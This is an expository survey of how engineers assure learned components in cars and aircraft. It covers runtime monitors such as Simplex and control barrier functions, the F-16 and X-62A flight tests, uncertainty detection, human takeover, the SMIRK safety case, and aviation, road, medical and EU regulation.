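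The competition problem closest to pedestrian detection uses a simplified YOLO detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels. In 66 of 72 cases, α,β-CROWN proved that at least one box still identifies the object after any small change to the pixels. To prove that a detector detects every pedestrian, the set X would have to contain every image of a pedestrian, including the person carrying a sheet of plywood. Nobody has been able to write that specification, and a faster verification tool would not provide it.

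## Can a simpler, trusted component keep a learned one safe?

Engineers who can't prove that a network is safe may still be able to limit the harm it can do. One way to do this is runtime assurance, which means monitoring a system in operation and switching to a trusted fallback before the system breaks a safety limit. The engineers then have to verify the monitor and the fallback, which can be much simpler than the network.

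### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the principle with two programs that sort lists. One is slow but proven correct. The other is fast but too complex to verify. The computer runs the fast program, allows it only to rearrange the list, and checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the program takes too long, the computer uses the slow one. The output is therefore always correct, whatever the fast program does.

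Control is harder, because there may be no way to check whether a steering command is the right one. But a command doesn't have to be right, provided that the fallback can still recover afterwards. At each step:

1. The untrusted, high-performance controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the machine would reach if it carried out the command.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could keep the machine safe from that state onwards.
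4. If it could, the switch passes the command on. If not, the switch sends the fallback's command instead.

Sha uses the Boeing 777, which has no learned controller, as a real-world example. Its normal control software is complex. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

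The proof covers the monitor, the switch and the fallback, so it holds for any primary controller. Developers can therefore change the primary controller without repeating the verification, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. This is a large advantage when the controller is a network that they keep retraining. Sha adds that engineers must show that faults in the untrusted software can't corrupt the trusted software or make it run late.

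### When to switch

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², which takes effect after half a second. The car travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m while braking, so the monitor must switch to the fallback before the gap falls below 50 m. At 49 m the car has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time, so a monitor that switched only after a limit was broken would act too late.

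The monitor also has to predict what the gap will be at its next check. If it runs ten times a second, the car travels 2 m between checks. If it checked only the current gap, it could approve a command at 51 m that leaves the gap at 49 m by the next check.

The 50 m figure depends on a model of the car and the road. If a wet road halves the deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 10 + 80 = 90 m to stop, and a monitor set to 50 m would act much too late. Setting it to 90 m for all roads would make the car brake unnecessarily on dry ones.

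For more complicated machines, engineers may be unable to write a formula for the switching point. The computer can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check that the path stays within the limits and ends somewhere safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that with these checks, engineers don't have to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. If the fallback fails to produce a new safe plan, the machine follows the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

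Engineers also have to decide whether and when to return control to the network after the fallback takes over. In the traditional design, the fallback stays in control permanently, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The paper's version returns control to the network once it is safe, and retrains the network during operation. But if control returns too readily, the machine may switch back and forth between the two controllers, which wears out its actuators and is unpleasant for passengers.

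### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows a smoother intervention. It is a function h of the machine's state x that is zero or positive when the machine is safe. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the usual condition, which limits how quickly h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x), where α is a positive constant

The condition allows h to fall quickly when it is large. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so a machine that starts in a safe state stays in one. At every moment, a safety filter selects the command that satisfies this condition and is closest to the learned controller's output.

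For the car, let h be the gap minus the braking distance, v²/10, leaving out the half-second delay. If u is the car's acceleration, the condition becomes u ≤ 5(αh/v − 1). With α set to 1 per second and the car still travelling at 20 m/s, the filter allows the following:

| Gap | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 (the car may hold its speed) |
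| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

A Simplex monitor for the same car would do nothing until the gap was close to 40 m and then brake fully. The barrier filter starts earlier and brakes more gently, and engineers can choose how early by changing α.

No command can satisfy all the conditions when safety constraints conflict with each other or with what the actuators can do. If a lorry is close behind the car, for example, a second barrier might forbid hard braking when the first requires it. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. Disturbances such as wind also weaken the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves only that a disturbed machine stays within a relaxed version of the safe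 set.

### Results from fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16s since 2014, with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly predicts the path of one fixed recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path would come within a safety buffer of the ground, the system takes over. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

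Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it in *Auto GCAS* with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, a 50-fold reduction. But a learned controller with the same protection would still need a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour on its own to meet civil aviation's target of 10⁻⁹.

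The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. The designers used the results to make the system wait until the pilot had less than 1.5 seconds left to start a successful recovery.

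The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for experiments, has a similar arrangement for learned controllers. According to The Air Current, its "safety trips" monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The trips date from the late 1990s, and engineers left them unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft to run machine-learning models.

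In December 2022, learned agents flew the X-62A in mock combat against simulated opponents. AFRL reports that the automatic trips let one team revise its agents and fly the new ones within hours, without new airworthiness problems. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran 21 test flights up to September 2023, by which time an agent was flying against a human pilot in a real F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph, and the safety pilots never had to disconnect the agent during the dogfights. That record doesn't include automatic trips, so it doesn't show how often the agents approached a limit.

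Engineers have also flown a barrier-function filter on the X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe five flights in September 2024. Their filter, Guardrails, simulates a backup manoeuvre (a level 180-degree turn) and computes h, the smallest safety margin along the simulated path. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0

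λ rises from close to zero far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, to 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. The constant β sets how sharply control passes from one to the other.

The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft completed all 14 tests and stayed within the altitude and position limits, although it bounced up and down when the pilot pushed against the altitude limits. It exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g because the filter used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. At 95% confidence, 14 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 19% per test, so most of the confidence in Guardrails has to come from the proof and its model.

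A human supplied the commands in all of these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a barrier filter to a neural-network controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. Learned agents have continued to fly under human supervision. The Aviationist (2026) reports that a Lockheed Martin agent practised evading missiles in over 100 tests on the X-62A. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced flights of a modified standard F-16 that the pilot can switch between human and AI control.

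### Faulty perception and missing fallbacks

These aircraft systems monitor quantities such as altitude, g-force and position, which conventional instruments can measure. The braking monitor needs the distance to an obstacle, and on a road that distance may come from a learned detector. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor has no distance to check and never switches. The car can then hit the pedestrian even though the proof that it can stop within 50 m is still correct.

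Engineers can allow for small errors. If the estimated gap may be up to 10% too long, a true gap of 50 m could read as 55 m, so the monitor should switch at a reading of 55 m. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) reports that barrier functions with such a margin assume a fixed bound on the error. Nobody can supply a useful bound for a pedestrian the detector doesn't see. Large margins also cause trouble. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) reports that filters that allow for every possible position become too cautious when it is unclear which way to steer around an obstacle, while filters based on a single estimated position tend to permit collisions as the error grows.

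One remedy is to give the monitor its own sensor, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) discusses the objection that the primary system will usually have better perception than the monitor, so the monitor may be unable to detect the primary system's errors. But if both use the same perception, they can fail together. A simple independent sensor is probably still worth having for hazards it can detect reliably, such as a large object directly ahead.

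Fenn and colleagues also consider how runtime assurance fits the aviation software levels. If a function needs level A, engineers can develop the monitor, switch and fallback to level A and the network to level C, but they must also show that the monitor detects every failure of the network in all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues doubt that engineers can develop a network to level C or show that a monitor detects all of its failures. Dmitriev and colleagues could fit a network into the existing standard only at level D, so the network itself still needs assurance even with a trusted monitor.

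The architecture also needs a safe state for the fallback to reach. A car can often stop, and an aircraft can circle until it runs low on fuel. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot for inspecting nuclear stores that slows down above one radiation level and halts above a higher one. Halting is reasonable for a robot with nobody aboard, but it may be dangerous for a car in a fast freeway lane. The Cruise car's fallback was to pull over, which was the wrong choice because a woman was underneath it.

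A fallback for one hazard can also create another. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that avoids the ground by flying into forbidden airspace. Auto GCAS has to stay inactive during aerial refuelling and during landing, when the aircraft is meant to fly towards the ground.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that can't check a network's answer may still be able to recognise inputs on which the network is likely to be wrong. Out-of-distribution detectors score how unfamiliar each input is. Some base the score on the network's confidence, and others on how far its internal response to an image lies from its responses to the training images. The system slows down or switches to its fallback when the score crosses a threshold.

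OpenOOD v1.5, a large comparison published by Jingyang Zhang and colleagues in 2023, tested these methods on networks trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, measuring how well each method picked out images of anything else. One of the best methods had an AUC of about 0.96 for images very unlike the training data, such as close-ups of textures, but only about 0.78 for new objects that resembled the familiar ones. Newer methods may score higher, but the hard cases matter most on a road, where an unusual pedestrian looks much like an ordinary one.

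False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. If a camera takes 30 frames a second and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, there would be 18 false alarms a minute. Waiting for ten flagged frames in a row would remove many of these, but it would take a third of a second, in which a car at 20 m/s travels nearly 7 m. The braking monitor would then have to act at about 57 m instead of 50 m.

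A learned component can also handle unfamiliar inputs correctly. The object detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested had seen no fog in training but performed almost as well with it as without it, so switching to the fallback whenever fog appeared would have been unnecessary. And a novelty detector that scores the whole image may miss a person carrying a sheet of plywood on a sunny street. Many novelty detectors are themselves learned, as Fenn and colleagues point out, so engineers have to assure them too.

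### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction expresses a network's uncertainty as a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Engineers first run the network on n labelled calibration examples that it did not see in training and compute an error score for each, such as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct class. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and, for an allowed error rate ε, use the score in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new image, the set contains every class whose score does not exceed the threshold.

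With 999 examples and ε = 0.1, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 possible positions in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 900, in which case the set contains the true class. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or badly calibrated, although an inaccurate network produces large sets. A monitor could let the car continue only if "pedestrian" is not in the set.

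The guarantee is an average over all conditions. Suppose a tenth of driving takes place at night. A system whose sets contain the true class 94% of the time by day and 54% at night still achieves 90% overall. If the car drives only at night, exchangeability no longer holds, and neither does the guarantee. That is why the thresholds that Taylor and colleagues set on clear days missed too many objects at night.

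Very low error rates also require a lot of data. To guarantee an error rate of one in a million, engineers need at least 999,999 calibration examples. With fewer, position (n + 1)(1 − ε) is past the end of the list, and only the set that contains every class has the required guarantee. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't avoid the long tests that the rule of three requires.

In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced a version that does not need exchangeability. It makes the sets larger after each error and slightly smaller after each success, which keeps the long-run error rate near the target even if conditions change. But the system has to find out whether each earlier answer was right. A car that predicts where another vehicle will be in two seconds can check two seconds later, but it usually gets no such feedback when it fails to detect a pedestrian.

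### People as the fallback

Many systems rely on a person to take over when the automation can't handle a situation, as Uber did with its operator in Tempe. People can deal with situations that nobody specified, but they need time to take over. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues analyzed 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. A car at 20 m/s travels 54 m in 2.7 seconds, so a warning to the driver would have to come at 104 m instead of 50 m.

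That average includes many urgent situations, in which people respond faster. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 20 m/s, the slowest would have travelled over 500 m before taking control. A fallback has to work for slow drivers as well as average ones. Even a driver who has touched the wheel may not yet understand the situation.

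Complacency is a separate problem. A person who trusts the automation may not notice when it fails. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people carry out two flight tasks by hand while automation watched for engine faults. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people noticed about a third of its failures. When its reliability kept changing, they noticed about 82%. People who had only the automation to watch caught nearly all the failures in both cases, so the main difficulty was dividing attention between tasks. Making a network more consistent may therefore make the person supervising it less alert.

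Even drivers who are watching the road may fail to intervene. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues reported test-track experiments in which 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour, until it failed to avoid an object in its path. Twenty-one of them crashed even though they were looking at the object. Many had expected the car to avoid it.

The X-62A's safety pilots are better placed to take over than these drivers. They are trained for the task, and their reaction time matters less because the safety trip stabilises the aircraft before they take control. Even so, Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting" because the aircraft still seems to be in trouble at first.

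## How is a safety case for a learned component built, and what do regulators accept?

Even with a trusted monitor and an alert supervisor, a manufacturer has to argue that the network is good enough for its part in the system. Nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, so the argument has to rely on the data, the training and the tests. Researchers at the University of York set out a six-stage method for building this argument in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) report in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* that developers have since applied AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

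Complete safety cases for learned components are rarely public. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) for a demonstration system that runs only in a simulator. Their industrial partners were so wary of liability that the researchers removed most traces of who had contributed what.

The system, SMIRK, brakes a car that is about to hit a pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car would reach in under four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the filter, checks whether the object resembles the training images. The car brakes fully only if the object passes the filter and satisfies a few simple rules, such as "pedestrians do not fly".

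### The six stages

| Stage | Claim | Sample requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The detector does what the braking system needs, in the stated conditions | Identify pedestrians the car would reach in under 4 seconds |
| 2. Requirements | The numerical requirements express that need correctly | Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m |
| 3. Data | The images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Include pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 m |
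| 4. Learning | The trained network meets the requirements on the developers' own test images | At most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 m |
| 5. Verification | It also meets them on images the developers never used | Miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences |
| 6. Deployment | The whole system is safe with the network installed | Process at least 10 images per second |

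The evidence for scoping is a hazard analysis and a description of the system and its surroundings. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else ("ghost braking"). They rated a miss as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake. Experiments on drivers who supervise automation give some reason to doubt the controllability rating.

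SMIRK's operational design domain is limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. AMLAS takes the system-level safety requirements as given and leaves the wider safety case to justify them. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so the car could run over someone lying in the road even if the argument about the detector is correct.

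**Requirements.** Borg and colleagues adapted most of their figures from the requirements for a similar detector in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, by Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues. Reviewers from the partner organisations then inspected the specification separately, met to compare findings, and added requirements about pedestrians' size and appearance.

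The safety case's weak point is how its numerical targets were chosen. The team took the 93% accuracy target from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that SMIRK could meet it, rather than deriving it from a tolerable number of deaths. This target is also looser than the sequence requirement. If a detector missed 7% of images independently, about 4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more misses, four times what the sequence requirement allows.

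The data came from the simulator, which combined eight human figures with 616 paths and speeds to produce 4,928 scenes with pedestrians. Another 100 scenes contained shapes such as cones and cubes. Scripts checked the images for errors and gaps, and the team compared the mix of figures with Swedish accident statistics. Men make up 57% of the pedestrians killed in Sweden and 50% of the pedestrians in the scenes.

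But a simulated scene contains only what someone adds to it, so the scenes included hardly any of the things the network might mistake for a person on a real road. Real photographs have more variety, but people have to label them. The AMLAS guidance cites a medical study in which a model made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists resolved their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

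**Learning.** The developers trained the network on three of the eight figures and kept two for their own tests. The evidence at this stage is a log of their choices and the results of those tests. They set the detector's confidence threshold to allow at most one false detection per 1,000 development images. The rate on their test images was 4.2 per 1,000, mostly because the detector mistook cones and spheres for people.

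The filter compresses the part of the image around the detected object and then reconstructs it. Because it learned from the training images, it reconstructs familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error marks an object as unfamiliar. With the filter, the rate fell to 0.12 per 1,000.

**Verification.** Engineers from a company that had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 images, nearly all showing the three remaining figures.

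| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 1,000 images within 80 m | at most 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the system with the filter met every requirement. However, they tested the last requirement against a limit of 3%, and its written limit is 1%. One of these figures may be a mistake. If 1% is correct, neither version passes, because the detector alone produces too many false detections and the filter causes too many repeated misses.

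The filter's mistakes were also concentrated on one figure, a male construction worker, who accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses it caused at all distances. The filter probably treated this figure as unfamiliar because the three training figures wore casual or business clothes. With the filter, the system missed about 2% of pedestrians within 80 m. If those misses were independent, only about 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more, but 2.3% did. The average miss rate looks acceptable even though the misses are concentrated on a figure representing people who often work in the road.

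**Deployment.** The team then ran the whole system in the simulator. The slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process, within the limit of 100. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, although it hit two pedestrians who started only 15 and 20 metres away. It never braked for the shapes in 13 other scenarios, and it passed again when the team varied the settings by up to 10%.

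By the rule of three, 50 successes with pedestrians rule out only failure rates above about 6%, and only if the scenarios are a random sample of real ones. The simulated radar also gave every pedestrian the same signature, unlike a real radar. AMLAS requires developers to log known errors at this stage so that designers of other parts of the car can allow for them. SMIRK's log includes pedestrians at the edge of the camera's view, and the system with the filter missed 22% of those.

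### Why a complete argument can still be wrong

SMIRK's safety case has all the parts that AMLAS requires, including independent testing, and every claim has evidence attached. A reviewer who checked only its structure would miss the problem with the sequence requirement, which can be found only by comparing the number in the specification with the number in the test.

People who write a safety case want to show that their system is safe, so they tend to notice evidence that supports this and overlook the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby designed their framework *Assurance 2.0* (2020) partly to counter this confirmation bias.

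It calls for deductive reasoning wherever possible, which means that the smaller claims, if true, must guarantee the larger one. This brings out unstated assumptions. For example, "the detector meets its requirements on the test images" does not guarantee "the detector meets its requirements on the road", so the safety case's author has to add a claim that the images represent the road and then find evidence for it.

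Authors also assess how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim, using confirmation measures. A common one, due to the statistician I. J. Good, compares how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true and if it were false:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Let C be "the filter accepts construction workers" and E the developers' own test results. Their test images contained no construction workers, so E was equally likely whether C was true or false. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the results gave no support to C, even though the filter added only 21 misses in those tests.

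The framework's other main tool is the defeater, a recorded reason to doubt a claim, piece of evidence or step in the argument. The people building the case look for defeaters deliberately, sometimes by arguing for the opposite conclusion. They must then refute each one, change the system or the case to deal with it, or accept it openly as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that a case has failed if a significant doubt remains that nobody can reduce. SMIRK's developers could respond to the doubt about construction workers by adding them to the training images, or by excluding roadworks from the operational design domain.

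It is harder to say how much confidence a team gains by resolving its defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 8|10 means that a team has resolved eight of ten defeaters. But the notation doesn't show how much each defeater matters, and a team that found one easy defeater and resolved it would get a perfect score of 1|1. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists "personal bias has affected the case" as a defeater and treats the calculation of confidence as an open research topic. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can capture confidence.

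None of these methods has a long record of use. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, publishes a separate set of assurance objectives for autonomous systems. SCSC (2022) acknowledges that they are based more on theory than on practice, although several projects had applied them.

### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case can also become wrong after an engineer signs it, because the software or its surroundings change. Continuous assurance links the claims to monitors in the running system. In the version Abeywickrama and colleagues propose, an engineer attaches a condition to a claim, such as an assumption about sensor data or a minimum confidence of 0.95. If the condition fails in service, the software reopens the claim for review. For SMIRK, a monitor could count how often the filter rejects a detected pedestrian, and a sudden rise near roadworks would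 reopen the claim that the data are complete.

After a software update, engineers classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain, and prioritize evidence for renewal by its cost and importance to safety. Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after an update to their prediction software. This method could have flagged the claims about buses for new tests, but only if someone had recorded that the rule for stopped school buses depended on that software.

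Abeywickrama and colleagues have implemented only the pre-deployment part for their nuclear inspection robot. When the results of one type of formal verification change, their tool rewrites the corresponding part of the argument. The monitoring and updating stages are still proposals.

### Aviation

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee's draft standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, follows a similar sequence to AMLAS but adds a check that the trained model still performs as well after engineers transfer it to the aircraft's computer. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish in June 2026 and still working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still listed ED-324 as a draft in late October 2026, with the target moved to 31 December.

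The standard's first edition covers only supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answers, and only models that stop learning before deployment. Developers can't use it if the hazard assessment calls for level A or B. The committee says these limits guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. It plans to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in a second edition.

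The regulators disagree about which evidence matters most. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and not enough on the model they deploy. It wants applicants to set requirements for the finished model's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how fully the data cover the valid inputs, then show that the model meets them. SMIRK's developers followed a careful process and still missed a requirement as written, which supports the FAA's view. But testing revealed SMIRK's faults with construction workers only because someone had included one in the test images, so measurements of a finished model also depend on a good process for choosing data.

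The FAA has agreed to a method of compliance for one neural network, from Collins Aerospace. The network suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots, who decide whether to follow them. The function is level D, and the network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Engineers can compare the network's outputs with the algorithm's, which makes it an easier case than a pedestrian detector.

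The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules first. It sorts AI systems into three levels by the human's role: level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems act under human oversight, and level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the software levels A to E. EASA will not initially accept learned components at software level A or B, whatever the human's role.

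EASA published its first proposed regulation on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets out general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in level 1 and level 2 systems. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the requirements to particular areas of aviation.

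On 3 June 2026 EASA also published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which gives applicants guidance before binding rules exist. The draft extends the guidance to level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that regulators should ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

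### Roads

The car standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, as in the Uber crash in Tempe. Under ISO 21448, developers look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, test the known ones, and keep searching for unknown ones until they judge the remaining risk small enough. The standard does not cover deliberate attacks. Borg and colleagues point out that it also leaves each company to decide how to collect evidence and argue that the evidence is sufficient.

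ISO/PAS 8800 applies the same approach to AI components in more detail. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, uses an object detector to show how the stages lead to an assurance argument. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers whole vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists subjects the case must address, but does not set a required level of safety.

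The United Nations rules set more numerical requirements. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. In its original form, it applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, at which the car must avoid a pedestrian crossing in plain view at a walking speed of up to 5 km/h. This requirement applies to the whole car, so an approval authority can test it without knowing how the detector works. The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety processes.

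The UN's vehicle forum also prepared broader rules for automated driving, with a vote scheduled for June 2026. The draft combines a safety case with audits, tests and in-service monitoring. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations. Manufacturers there certify their own cars, and NHTSA acts mainly through investigations and recalls, which means much of the scrutiny comes after deployment.

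### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, can approve some changes to a model in advance. Congress authorised these "predetermined change control plans" in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer describes in the plan the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

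Suppose a company sells a device that warns of sepsis. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on each hospital's records if the new version detects at least 60% of cases on a fixed test set and produces no more false alarms than the old one. Using the model to diagnose a different disease would fall outside the plan. The agency would rely on the test to catch a bad update, so an error in the test's definition of sepsis could pass into every later version.

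### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A 2026 amendment postponed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include safety components of power grids and road traffic management. For AI in products that already need a safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

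The high-risk requirements do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU must take those requirements into account when it writes rules for these industries. In NPA 2025-07, EASA proposes how to do this for aviation.

### Which evidence regulators trust

Most of these rules favour a model that stays fixed after approval, because a test result applies to the version tested, and a system that kept learning in use would have no fixed version to test. The American plans for medical devices allow later changes, but only those the manufacturer can describe beforehand and check with an agreed test.

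Regulators also accept a network more readily when something outside it can catch its mistakes. A pilot judges the Collins network's advice, and EASA began with systems that assist people or work under their oversight. Relying on a person is reasonable if they have time to check the output, but it is much less convincing for a pedestrian detector, whose supervisor may have two seconds to do so.

These rules rely less on mathematical proof than research does. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis of neural networks and runtime monitors among the methods EASA is still exploring for showing compliance. EASA does ask applicants for measurable limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data, but it has had to fund research into how to establish such limits in practice.

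The restriction to level C probably reflects the limits of testing, although the committee attributes it to the novelty of the technology. Level C corresponds to failures that should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this directly takes 300,000 hours without such a failure, which 100 aircraft flying around the clock would complete in about four months. The limit for level B is 100 times stricter, so the same fleet would need about 34 years.

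## How did assured autonomy and AI safety become separate fields, and how did they meet?

Assured autonomy grew out of certifying aircraft, cars and other equipment that could already kill people. Its engineers took up machine learning when manufacturers began building it into that equipment. AI safety researchers were first concerned with machines that nobody had built yet, and they took up ordinary neural networks largely because they hoped to learn something about more capable successors. By about 2016, both fields were studying the same kind of software.

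### From safety engineering to assured autonomy

Two reviews in 2016 warned that a lack of assurance was holding back autonomous systems. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, stressed that these systems need a strong degree of trust. According to the University of York, a British review for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, found that assuring and regulating robots was one of the biggest obstacles to benefiting from them.

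DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy programme the following year. In the announcement (DARPA, 2017), programme manager Sandeep Neema said that existing standards mostly assumed a human operator and a system that stops learning once it enters service. DARPA considered it impractical to rely only on physical trials to show that an autonomous system has no more accidents than a human operator, because this could take millions of trials and perhaps decades, much as Kalra and Paddock had calculated for cars.

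The programme aimed instead for what DARPA calls continual assurance. Engineers state the safety goals explicitly, produce evidence at the design stage that the system meets them, and keep updating that evidence while the system operates. After 18 months of research, teams had tried their methods on air, land and underwater vehicles, according to DARPA (2020).

The University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme ran from 2018 to 2023 with £12 million from the university and Lloyd's Register Foundation. Led by John McDermid, a software safety specialist, it funded 26 demonstration projects and published 169 peer-reviewed papers, according to the university's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. During this period, York researchers also developed AMLAS, the method used for SMIRK's safety case. A £10 million Centre for Assuring Autonomy has replaced the programme.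 Its priorities include assurance after deployment, and it has a new doctoral programme with 12 students in its first year, according to the university's *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy*.

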